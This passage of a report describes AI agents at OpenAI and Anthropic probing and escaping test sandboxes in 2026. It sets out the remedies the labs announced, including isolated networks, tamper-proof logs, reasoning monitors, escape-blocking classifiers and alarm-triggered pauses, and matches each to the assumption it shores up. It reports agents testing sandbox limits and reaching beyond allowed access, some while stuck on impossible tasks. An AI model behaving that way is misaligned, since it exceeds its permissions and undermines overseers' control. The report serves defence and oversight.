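Disconnection also makes work harder at a laboratory whose researchers need to share data and computers. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security to measure how much productivity would be lost, but it had not focused on corresponding physical protections. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

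An operator can also monitor the agent from outside the sandbox, on the host or the network, where the agent should be unable to edit the record. CoSAI recommends logs that agents can't write to and that show any later changes. It also recommends that sandboxes raise an alarm whenever they block an action, because a silent block doesn't warn the operator that an agent is testing the sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent on 9 July, ten days before the alert that led to the shutdown.

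### The remedies announced so far

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans in late August 2026. Anthropic had begun some of its measures in April, when it decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences.

| Remedy | Laboratory | Assumption it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine sandboxes for high-risk code | OpenAI | No usable flaw |
| Stronger isolation for risky hacking tests, with models searching it for flaws | Anthropic | No usable flaw |
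| Automated security testing and repair | OpenAI | Timely patching, correct configuration |
| A check of the sandbox before every test | Anthropic | Correct configuration |
| Tighter limits on package servers and similar services, or replacements for them | OpenAI | Safe channels |
| A default block on outgoing traffic from computing clusters | Anthropic | Safe channels |
| Training that rewards stopping when a task is broken or impossible | OpenAI | Limited effort |
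| Confirmation that each test has a solution | Anthropic | Limited effort |
| Separate network controls for the sandbox and the cluster around it | OpenAI | Independent layers |
| Monitoring of written reasoning whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests | OpenAI | Attempts noticed |
| Central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for problems | Anthropic | Attempts noticed |
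| A pause if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false | OpenAI | Agent stopped in time |
| A classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run | Anthropic | Attempts noticed, agent stopped in time |

The two remedies for limited effort reduce the agent's willingness to attack, not its ability. They should help with agents like those in July, many of which had impossible tasks. They would help less if an outsider had hijacked the agent, since the outsider could keep giving it new instructions.

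Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions rather than as claims about the test. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if the connection turns out to be open, whereas the assurance its models received in Irregular's tests was false.

These measures have slowed work at both companies. OpenAI paused some training and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features for a while.

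Some of the work is unfinished. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end tests automatically when staff don't answer an alarm. Anthropic has set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for its central records, which it describes as a move toward "eyes on everything".
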